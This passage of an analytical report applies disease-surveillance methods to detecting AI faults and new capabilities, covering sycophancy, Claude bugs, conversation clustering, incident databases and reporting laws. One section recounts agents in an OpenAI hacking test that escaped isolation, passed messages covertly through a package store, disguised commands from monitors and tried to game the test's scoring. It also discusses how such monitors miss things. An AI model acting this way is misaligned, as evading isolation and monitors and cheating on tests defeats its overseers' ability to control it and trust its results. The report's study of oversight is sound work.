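Staff monitored user feedback and internal data over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Two days is fast, but the problem was easy to detect. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone could notice flattery in an ordinary conversation. An ability that only a few specialists would think to use could go unnoticed for much longer.

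The testers' unease looks like a good early signal in hindsight, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge its positive predictive value. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it does not report how often testers had doubts about the ones that turned out well. It has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence alone if necessary. If testers wrote down a verdict before every release, like the "nothing seen" entries suggested above for evaluation reports, the record would eventually show how many false alarms that policy produces.

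### Complaints that pointed nowhere

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, according to the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Two unrelated bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among servers increased the misrouting, which peaked two days later at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

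Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change it had made that day. Each bug had different effects on different types of computer, producing what the company called "a confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. Its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the bugs on 9 September and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped isolate them.

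Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The errors were also concentrated among certain users, because a conversation that reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A test made up of separate questions would show a slightly lower average even if some users were getting repeated bad answers.

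Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes of complaints about Claude Code. On 4 March, the company reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default. From 26 March, a bug made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming. Staff began looking into complaints in early March, but they struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and at first neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the problems.

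A broader set of tests eventually found a 3% drop caused by the instruction. Changes of that size are hard to detect. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, evaluators would need to run about 2,900 independent tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The news was a late signal. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had restored the old reasoning setting and fixed the bug, but before it added the instruction about length.

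Complaints are useful for finding faults like these but less likely to reveal a new ability, since few people complain that a product has become unexpectedly good. Such an ability is more likely to show up in what people use the model for, or in what it does when nobody is directing it.

### Eight weeks of signs before the Hugging Face discovery

OpenAI intended to keep most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face isolated from the internet and from each other during their hacking test. The agents got around both restrictions and used a shared store of software packages as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. The table combines that timeline with the company's longer technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

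| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detected unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
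| 4–5 July | The software store failed, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert | Staff found that the store had been compromised, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals | The company contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

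OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something on four occasions before the company connected them, about eight weeks after the first. The alarm on 27 June was correct, and the responders traced the activity to a hacking test. OpenAI does not explain why they let the test continue. They may have thought the activity was harmless because suspicious activity seems normal in a hacking test. The team that had seen the message board in May could have helped them interpret the alert differently, much as the several doctors in Wuhan needed to learn about each other's patients.

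Some of the intrusion was also too fast for daily monitoring. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A system that compared each day's total with a baseline would have raised the alarm only after thousands of actions.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

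METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates on OpenAI's side of the table come from the company's own account. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read. Even so, a monitor would be safer relying on records that the agents it monitors cannot write to.

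Finding and exploiting software flaws was already a listed capability, and OpenAI was testing it at the time. But the test was not designed to measure how much separate agents could achieve by pooling their work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Scoring each agent separately would not reveal this. Of the three episodes, this one comes closest to showing an unlisted capability, though the agents' willingness to break the rules was a behaviour rather than a capability.

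The incident also suggests that watching a few impossible tasks closely might reveal unexpected behaviour sooner than watching every task equally, because agents that cannot succeed in the intended way have more reason to try something else. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), some of which may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

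OpenAI later found an earlier sign in the agents' written reasoning. Attempts to probe their surroundings had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The company believes its current monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. But it improved the monitor using hindsight about this incident, so this is like testing an outbreak detector on the outbreak used to tune it. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor.

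OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most serious alerts. If on-call staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, tracing the June alert to a hacking test would not have been enough to keep the test running. The drawback is that activity is interrupted for every alert staff cannot quickly rule out, and how often that happens will depend on the monitor's specificity.

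Other developers probably have this problem too. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Finding unlisted uses in conversations

A developer could look for unlisted abilities in what people ask its models to do. It can't have staff read millions of private conversations, but software can group them and show staff only descriptions of the groups. Anthropic described a system of this kind, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in five steps:

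1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or so, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the summaries that lie close together.
4. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group, along with some from outside it, and writes a title and description. It then arranges related groups under broader headings.
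5. The system removes groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a language model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

A use can form a group without anyone naming it in advance. When Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, the system reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it helped staff find a network of accounts that were using Claude to produce search engine spam. The accounts formed a recognisable group even though no single conversation looked like a violation.

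Anthropic has since used the method to track changes over time in how people use Claude, publishing the results in a series of reports called the Economic Index. The September 2025 report put educational tasks at 12.4% of conversations, up from 9.3% around the start of the year. The rise could be because Claude became better at teaching, but it could equally be because the mix of users changed.

The privacy protections limit what such a system can find. Suppose it samples a million conversations and shows only groups of at least 500. A use that accounts for 0.01% of conversations would appear about 100 times, too few to be shown. Common clustering algorithms also put every conversation into some group, so a hundred requests for something new would probably end up among the most similar old requests. Analysts could partly correct for this by tracking how many conversations fit their assigned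 group poorly.

A group of requests also shows only what people attempt, since they may keep asking for something the model does poorly. Developers also cannot see what people do with open models on their own computers. This matters because cheap open models were among the tools behind the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported.

### Using one model to explore another

The nearest AI counterpart to untargeted sequencing is a program that keeps inventing tasks for a model, rather than waiting for users to discover what it can do. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces one in which a "scientist" model investigates a "subject" model, which can be a copy of the scientist.

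The scientist looks at a random selection of tasks from an archive and proposes a new type of task, with code to run and score it. It checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty. The program then retrieves the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it is not different enough to be interesting. The subject makes several attempts at each remaining task. Code scores tasks with a single right answer, while GPT-4o judges the more open-ended ones. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds every completed task to the archive.

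GPT-4o played both roles in the main experiment. The program ran 5,000 rounds and kept 1,330 tasks, which fell into 25 broad groups, including puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Each task cost about $0.10 to create, so a search of this size would cost a few hundred dollars.

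The search was far from complete. The program kept about 27% of proposals over the whole run, and around 20% were still new after 5,000 rounds. This decline was too small to show how much remained to be found, whereas a steep fall would have suggested that the program was running out of things to find.

Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgements of the subject's answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of automatic passes that the reviewers agreed with and the share of the reviewers' passes that the automatic scoring also passed. The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a surprising ability.

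One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight shows the difficulty. The task gave three views of a solid object, most naturally read as a box with a pyramid on top. GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid and gave its height as both 3 units and 5 units. This answer looks wrong, but Lu and colleagues present it as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

Unlike a sequencing machine, which can read genetic material that nobody has imagined, the scientist can test only the tasks it generates. A task that is new to the archive may still involve an ability that evaluators have known about for years. The experiments also used 2024 models answering mostly self-contained questions, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours with tools. A search that tests one model at a time would not have found that OpenAI's agents were pooling their work.

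A developer could get a more useful signal by keeping the archive and giving the same tasks to each new model. Lu and colleagues showed that this is practical by running all 1,330 tasks on Llama 3 8B, a weaker model. The developer would then look for types of task that the old model consistently failed and the new one consistently passes. Scoring errors would produce some false discoveries. If the old model had failed 1,000 tasks and the scoring wrongly passed 5% of failures, a new model with no new abilities would still appear to pass about 50 of them. People would need to check the apparent gains, starting with groups of related tasks on which results improved together.

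### A worked example with photographs

A new model might be unexpectedly good at working out where a photograph was taken. This ability would be useful to both historians and stalkers, and none of the three developers' lists described above includes it as a domain. The numbers that follow are invented.

The developer samples one million conversations at random each week and sorts them into 2,000 groups. It keeps the group definitions fixed so that the weeks are comparable. One group consists of questions about where a photograph was taken. Over the past year it has averaged 400 conversations a week, with a standard deviation of 40. Because the sample size is fixed, growth in the number of users does not affect the count.

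With 2,000 groups, the alarm threshold has to be high. The developer's staff can quickly check about one false alarm a week, so each group should produce one only about once in 2,000 weeks. If the counts follow a normal distribution, that means a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations above the average, or 532 conversations for this group. Real counts would exceed it by chance more often than once in 2,000 weeks, as they do in disease surveillance.

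| Week | Conversations | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 0.25 |
| 2 (new model released) | 455 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 540 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 760 | 9.0 |

The alarm goes off in week 3, before anyone knows whether the model can actually do what people are asking.

Staff first check the ordinary explanations. One business may have built a product that sends hundreds of similar requests, which staff can check by counting accounts instead of conversations. A new upload button may have brought in more photographs of every kind, in which case other groups involving images should have grown too. An update to the summarising software may have moved conversations between groups, which staff can test by running the new software on an old sample.

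Publicity is harder to rule out. A popular online game about guessing locations could double the number of these requests without any change in the model. In that case, they should also have increased among people still using the old model. A rise only among the new model's users is better evidence of a new ability, but some of them may have switched because they heard it was good at guessing locations.

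Only a controlled test can settle whether the ability is real. The developer asks staff in many countries to take 200 photographs, remove the location data and keep them off the internet. Evaluators show every photograph to both the old and new models, neither of which has web search, and count an answer as correct if it is within 25 kilometres of where the photograph was taken. Suppose the old model locates 20% of the photographs and the new one locates 35%. The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 9 points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

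If both models had scored 35%, the ability would still be real, but users would have discovered it some time after it appeared. Evaluators could test older models to find out when it appeared. If both had scored 20%, publicity would be the more likely explanation. The evaluators should still repeat the test with web search and image-editing tools before concluding this, because users may have had those tools.

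In the confirmed case, the evaluators write down the conditions and the 25-kilometre criterion as a case definition and give the same test to every later model. They also have to keep the photographs out of any model's training data.

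## What happens when epidemiological methods are applied to AI incident records?

Researchers applying epidemiological methods to real AI data have mostly used incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI failures and harms. These databases draw largely on news reports, which have turned out to be a poor basis for estimating how often AI causes harm.

### Why a count of incidents is hard to interpret

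The three influences on a raw incident count multiply together:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms that people report.

Mengesha and colleagues work through an example in which the last term matters little, because American rules require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the cars' mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage, partly from milestones announced by the operator Waymo, but the rate would have risen only if the true mileage were below about 108 million.

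Few other kinds of AI harm have a reporting rule like this, so researchers mostly rely on the news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions. The count therefore depends partly on what a small group of people happens to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger database, with 9,218 incidents, that uses software to select and group news articles. The software links articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a case that stays in the news for months can appear as several incidents. Some of the selections are also odd. In June 2026, for example, the database applied the label "AI incident" to a retinal implant that had restored partial vision to a blind patient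 in China.

The two databases also use different case definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD counts an incident only if harm has occurred and lists potential dangers separately as "hazards".

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of harms passed each step, only 12% would reach the database. If press interest then raised the pass rate at one step to 90%, the count would rise by 29% with no change in harm. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user will probably pass every step, but harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't.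 Similarly, most patients with unexplained pneumonia never entered China's reporting system.

### Phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues try to correct for these problems and then place each type of harm in one of six phases: "no evidenced occurrence", "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion", "endemic and unmitigated", "endemic and mitigated", and "rare and mitigated". "Endemic" means continuing at a fairly steady level. Officials might just monitor a rare harm but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

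Their method makes up to three corrections. One is for delay, since reports of recent incidents are still arriving. For example, if 60% of incidents usually reach the database within a month, an analyst who sees six from last month would estimate that ten occurred. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop on managing AI incidents, McGregor (2026) called for measures of this kind.

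To correct for exposure, analysts divide the incident count by the amount of use, such as miles driven. To correct for media attention, they use Google search volumes to estimate how many incidents a database would record at a given level of public interest, then work with the difference between that estimate and the actual number. A rule then assigns each month to a phase based on how far its corrected figure is from the average and whether it has been rising over three months.

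### A test against collision records

Self-driving cars are a rare case where the results can be checked. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

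The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also assigned phases to each series separately. The two agreed in 15.3% of months. To judge that figure, it helps to know how often they would agree by chance. For each phase, an analyst multiplies the share of months that one series spends in it by the share for the other, and then adds up the products. The news series spent 54% of months in "no evidenced occurrence" and the collision series spent none, so that phase contributes nothing. The other five contribute 9.7% in total. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

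κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

This test is harsh because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so the phases could not match in those months. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only about 0.40. The phases matched in 13 of those 39 months, against roughly 8 expected by chance. The news series therefore did slightly better than the overall figure suggests, but it would still be of little use to an official.

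Abraham and colleagues also say the comparison covers 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has 74 months, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The percentages match a total of 85 (13 out of 85 is 15.3%), so the dates may be wrong. If the collision series continued to January 2026, the news series would have had 11 empty months at the end, which would have lowered the agreement. The abstract of the later International Conference on Machine Learning version repeats the kappa of 0.062 but doesn't give a number of months.

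The test is also better evidence about the news data than about the corrections. California's mileage figures covered only 48 months, so much of the comparison used counts rather than rates. The researchers did not correct for media attention because they judged that bursts of coverage about self-driving cars are brief. The database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, neither of which the state's records of autonomous testing cover.

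Cruise's experience suggests that media attention does affect risk estimates based on news reports. In October 2023, one of the company's robotaxis reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average risk level in the news series was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the story attracted so much coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but an official who relied on the news could easily have missed that the suspension had worked.

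Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase and treat the statistics as one input. As an illustration, they read the incident reports themselves, set aside the Tesla cases and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's appearance in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. Their conclusion is plausible, but this example is weak evidence that an expert panel would succeed elsewhere. They describe no independent panel that worked without seeing the collision data. They also acknowledge that the turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

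### The deepfake break

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, have no equivalent of the collision records. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The monthly count stayed close to zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After correcting for exposure and media attention, they found that the risk had already shifted in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run level for the remaining 43 months.

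The result depends on a weak measure of exposure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or see, so the researchers counted the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. Older stars count for less, with a weight of

2^(−*t*/24)

for a star given *t* months ago, so its weight halves every two years. Stars show how many people are interested in a program's code. They do not show how often anyone runs it, and they exclude people who make deepfakes through a website or an app.

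The March 2022 date for the break is also uncertain. It moved to February 2022 or September 2021 when the researchers varied how quickly stars lose weight. When they let the algorithm divide the period more finely, the jump came in January 2023. All of these versions show low risk early on and higher risk later, which is the more reliable finding.

The finer division also casts doubt on whether the risk stayed high. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet the corrected risk was back near its long-run average because the programs had gained so many stars. The researchers do not determine whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or the stars had grown faster than actual use.

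The most encouraging finding is that risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. But the database recorded only about one deepfake incident every four months at the time, and the comparison covers three months on either side of the change, so one or two incidents more or fewer could have changed the result.

The deepfake study shows how far incident records can lag behind capabilities. The researchers could date the break to 2022 only by looking back over years of data. An analyst working in the spring of 2022 would have seen almost no incidents. Testing the programs directly would have shown how convincing their output was without waiting for anyone to use it.

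### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler approach that compares only two periods. They first write a precise question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The question has the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" It serves much the same purpose as a case definition.

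The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in each period, using the best evidence available. The researchers rank evidence in four tiers:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a range from experts;
4. no estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

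The option to decline to answer stops analysts from treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred. If the data are good enough, the two trends give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing two periods cancels out constant errors. If a database records 5% of cases in both years, the trend is still correct. The method fails if the share changes, which a burst of media attention can cause.

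Even with a precise question, people disagree about which incidents count. The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matches and compared its choices with those of a few human reviewers. Pairs of reviewers had an average kappa of 0.56 when judging whether an incident matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars, while the model's average kappa with the reviewers was 0.69. With only three reviewers on that question, the difference means little, but the disagreement among them suggests that incident counts depend a fair amount on individual judgement.

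### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example is about American users who seek support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
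| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the trajectory is labelled "Mitigating". The label is easy to misread because, on these figures, 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

The researchers estimated these numbers from public figures, whereas a developer could count real conversations in its own usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot and multiplied it by their estimate of weekly American users, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

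They estimated the harmful share from OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to self-harm conversations, assuming that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 2024 rate of 0.60 is therefore their starting assumption. OpenAI described the test conversations as "challenging", so the true share in ordinary conversations was probably lower.

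The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's improvement on hard cases carried over to everyday use and to other companies' chatbots. If the share of ordinary responses that were harmful had instead stayed at 5%, the number of harmful responses would have risen from 200,000 to 600,000. The estimate also treats all users alike, although most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers.

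Incident databases contributed little. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found one relevant case in the OECD database for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

The researchers give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Escalating" 9.8% and "Unclassifiable" 31.6%. To get these figures, they assume that harm estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2 and exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They then use a computer to draw many possible values and classify each draw.

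In this calculation, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method then treats only the difference between these shares, about 69%, as classifiable and divides it proportionally between "Mitigating" and "Escalating". The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

The uncertainty factors are rough guesses. The method also draws the harm and exposure figures independently, which overstates the uncertainty in this example. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the harmful share, so an error in the number of conversations would affect both figures and cancel out of the rate. A more serious concern is that the factors make little allowance for the possibility that OpenAI's test results do not represent ordinary conversations.

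### Deliberate misuse and new kinds of harm

The method mostly failed when people used AI to cause harm on purpose. The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or investment scams that use deepfakes. Attackers do not announce their attempts, and failed attacks often go unreported, so there is no good count of attempts to use as a denominator.

The numerator was no better for cyberattacks. In annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations sent data to Verizon. None of the sources recorded how much the attackers had used AI.

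The researchers could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator. That population hardly changes from year to year, so dividing by it cannot show whether attempts became more common or more successful. Accidental harm can also be impossible to classify, as with wrongful arrests caused by facial-recognition errors, for which the researchers found too little data to establish a trend.

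These gaps matter for capability monitoring because deliberate misuse is the main danger in several of the domains that developers watch most closely, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues also state that their method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm. An analyst has to name the risk event before counting it. The method is therefore similar to sentinel surveillance of a listed disease, and the list has to come from another source.

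### Recording routine use

Another way to get a denominator is to record every use of a system instead of waiting for reports of harm. In 2025, Tempest-Walters proposed this for doctors, lenders and other professionals who consult AI, and called it "AI epidemiology". The journal *AI & Society* accepted a revised version of the proposal in July 2026.

Software would reduce each consultation to eight fields: the task, the AI's recommendation, its reasons, the severity of harm if the recommendation is wrong, a score for how well it follows the relevant policy, a score for how well evidence supports it, whether the professional overrode it, and what the professional did instead. In one hypothetical case, an AI advises a lender to reject a mortgage because the applicant has been employed only briefly. The advice follows the lender's policy but gets a low evidence score, because research shows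 that a short employment history is a weak predictor of default once income is stable. The lender then reviews the case again.

A language model would assign the scores, so one AI system would be scoring another. In a small trial on published conversations, the model gave the same scores on a second run, which shows that its scoring is consistent but not that it is accurate. Two systems trained on similar data could have learned the same errors.

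Nobody has yet shown that low scores predict bad outcomes, and Tempest-Walters leaves that question to later studies. If low scores do predict bad outcomes, an institution could calculate how often a certain kind of advice goes wrong, because it would also have a record of the advice that went right. The design is still unlikely to reveal a new capability, since it covers only professional tasks that already have a written policy and an evidence base.

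### Which AI incidents must companies report?

A few governments now require AI companies to report certain incidents. These rules are the closest AI equivalent to a list of notifiable diseases, and the table shows the main ones as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide AI for uses such as recruitment, credit or medical devices | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
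| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Not postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The same incidents as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July postponed the main deadlines for high-risk systems. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by SRD Rechtsanwälte, another law firm. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, so its date did not formally change. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has little to apply to until they take effect. The obligations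 for general-purpose models, including reporting, continue on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

The amendments may also make European data less scattered. The EU's AI Office will receive incident reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and about AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk also report to the AI Office. Reports about other high-risk systems go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports.

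Sidhu and colleagues describe the four parts of California's definition. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if it leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, under the conditions described earlier. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

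An early version of New York's law set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition. Illinois has also enacted reporting rules for advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of California's law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting. This is probably because two of the threshold's four parts require death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. Officials would also have had to decide whether the agents' attempts to disguise their actions materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

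In disease reporting, by contrast, a novel influenza virus is notifiable however ill the patient is, so the two mild Californian cases in 2009 were notifiable. If the AI rules followed this model, a company would have to report agents that break out of a test and enter another company's systems, even if no one is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect near-miss reports, and that AI has no widely used system for doing so.

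California may move in this direction. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement such laws, includes getting enough information about serious incidents among the tasks California still faces.

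A broader definition would produce more reports, but officials would still need to know how much people use the systems. California already collects both incident reports and usage data for self-driving cars, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. For chatbots, the equivalent usage data would be a regular count of conversations by type from the companies that run them.

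## How should monitoring effort be divided between known and unknown domains?

Health ministries must divide their surveillance budgets between familiar viruses and ones nobody has seen yet. WHO's *Crafting the mosaic* (2023) sets out which methods suit each surveillance objective for respiratory viruses. It labels methods "core" if countries at any income level might aim for them, and "enhanced" if they can help but may need more resources.

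| | Detecting a new virus | Tracking known viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Reports of unusual events from health workers and communities; notifiable-disease reporting; laboratory networks; outbreak investigations | Sentinel sites with laboratory testing; notifiable-disease reporting; laboratory networks; monitoring of hospital capacity |
| Enhanced | Searches of news and social media; syndromic surveillance; monitoring of high-risk groups | Death records; hospital diagnosis codes; more detailed clinical data; special studies |

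Syndromic surveillance is an optional extra for detecting a new virus. WHO relies mainly on people who can report anything odd and on laboratories that can identify the cause. It suggests triggers for health workers, such as a cluster of severe pneumonia in a family or workplace, but also wants them to be free to report anything else that seems unusual.

This fits the history of H7N9 and COVID-19, which doctors were the first to notice. But WHO developed the framework through surveys and consultations, including a global meeting of 340 people, so it mostly reflects expert judgement about which mix works best. The two columns also overlap. In Laos, for example, sentinel surveillance has helped identify human infections with novel influenza viruses.

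WHO has since extended close monitoring to more viruses. Its influenza network has 160 laboratories in 130 countries. WHO's *Expanding the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (2025) announced guidance on also using the network for the COVID-19 virus and respiratory syncytial virus, with minimum standards for each. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, bases its version on the part of the mosaic that deals with known viruses. The extension therefore adds viruses to the monitoring list but no method for finding unlisted ones.

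It is also a fairly cheap way to lengthen a list, because a clinic can take one swab and a laboratory can test it for three viruses. AI domains have less in common, so a laboratory with a simulated company network for hacking tests would need quite different equipment, and probably human volunteers, to test persuasion.

### A simple model

Suppose a share *q* of important AI advances fall in listed domains. Close testing detects a listed advance with probability *s* and never detects an unlisted one. Broad watching, which includes user reports, usage monitoring and untargeted testing, detects any advance with probability *t*. If the two methods work independently, a listed advance escapes both with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*), so

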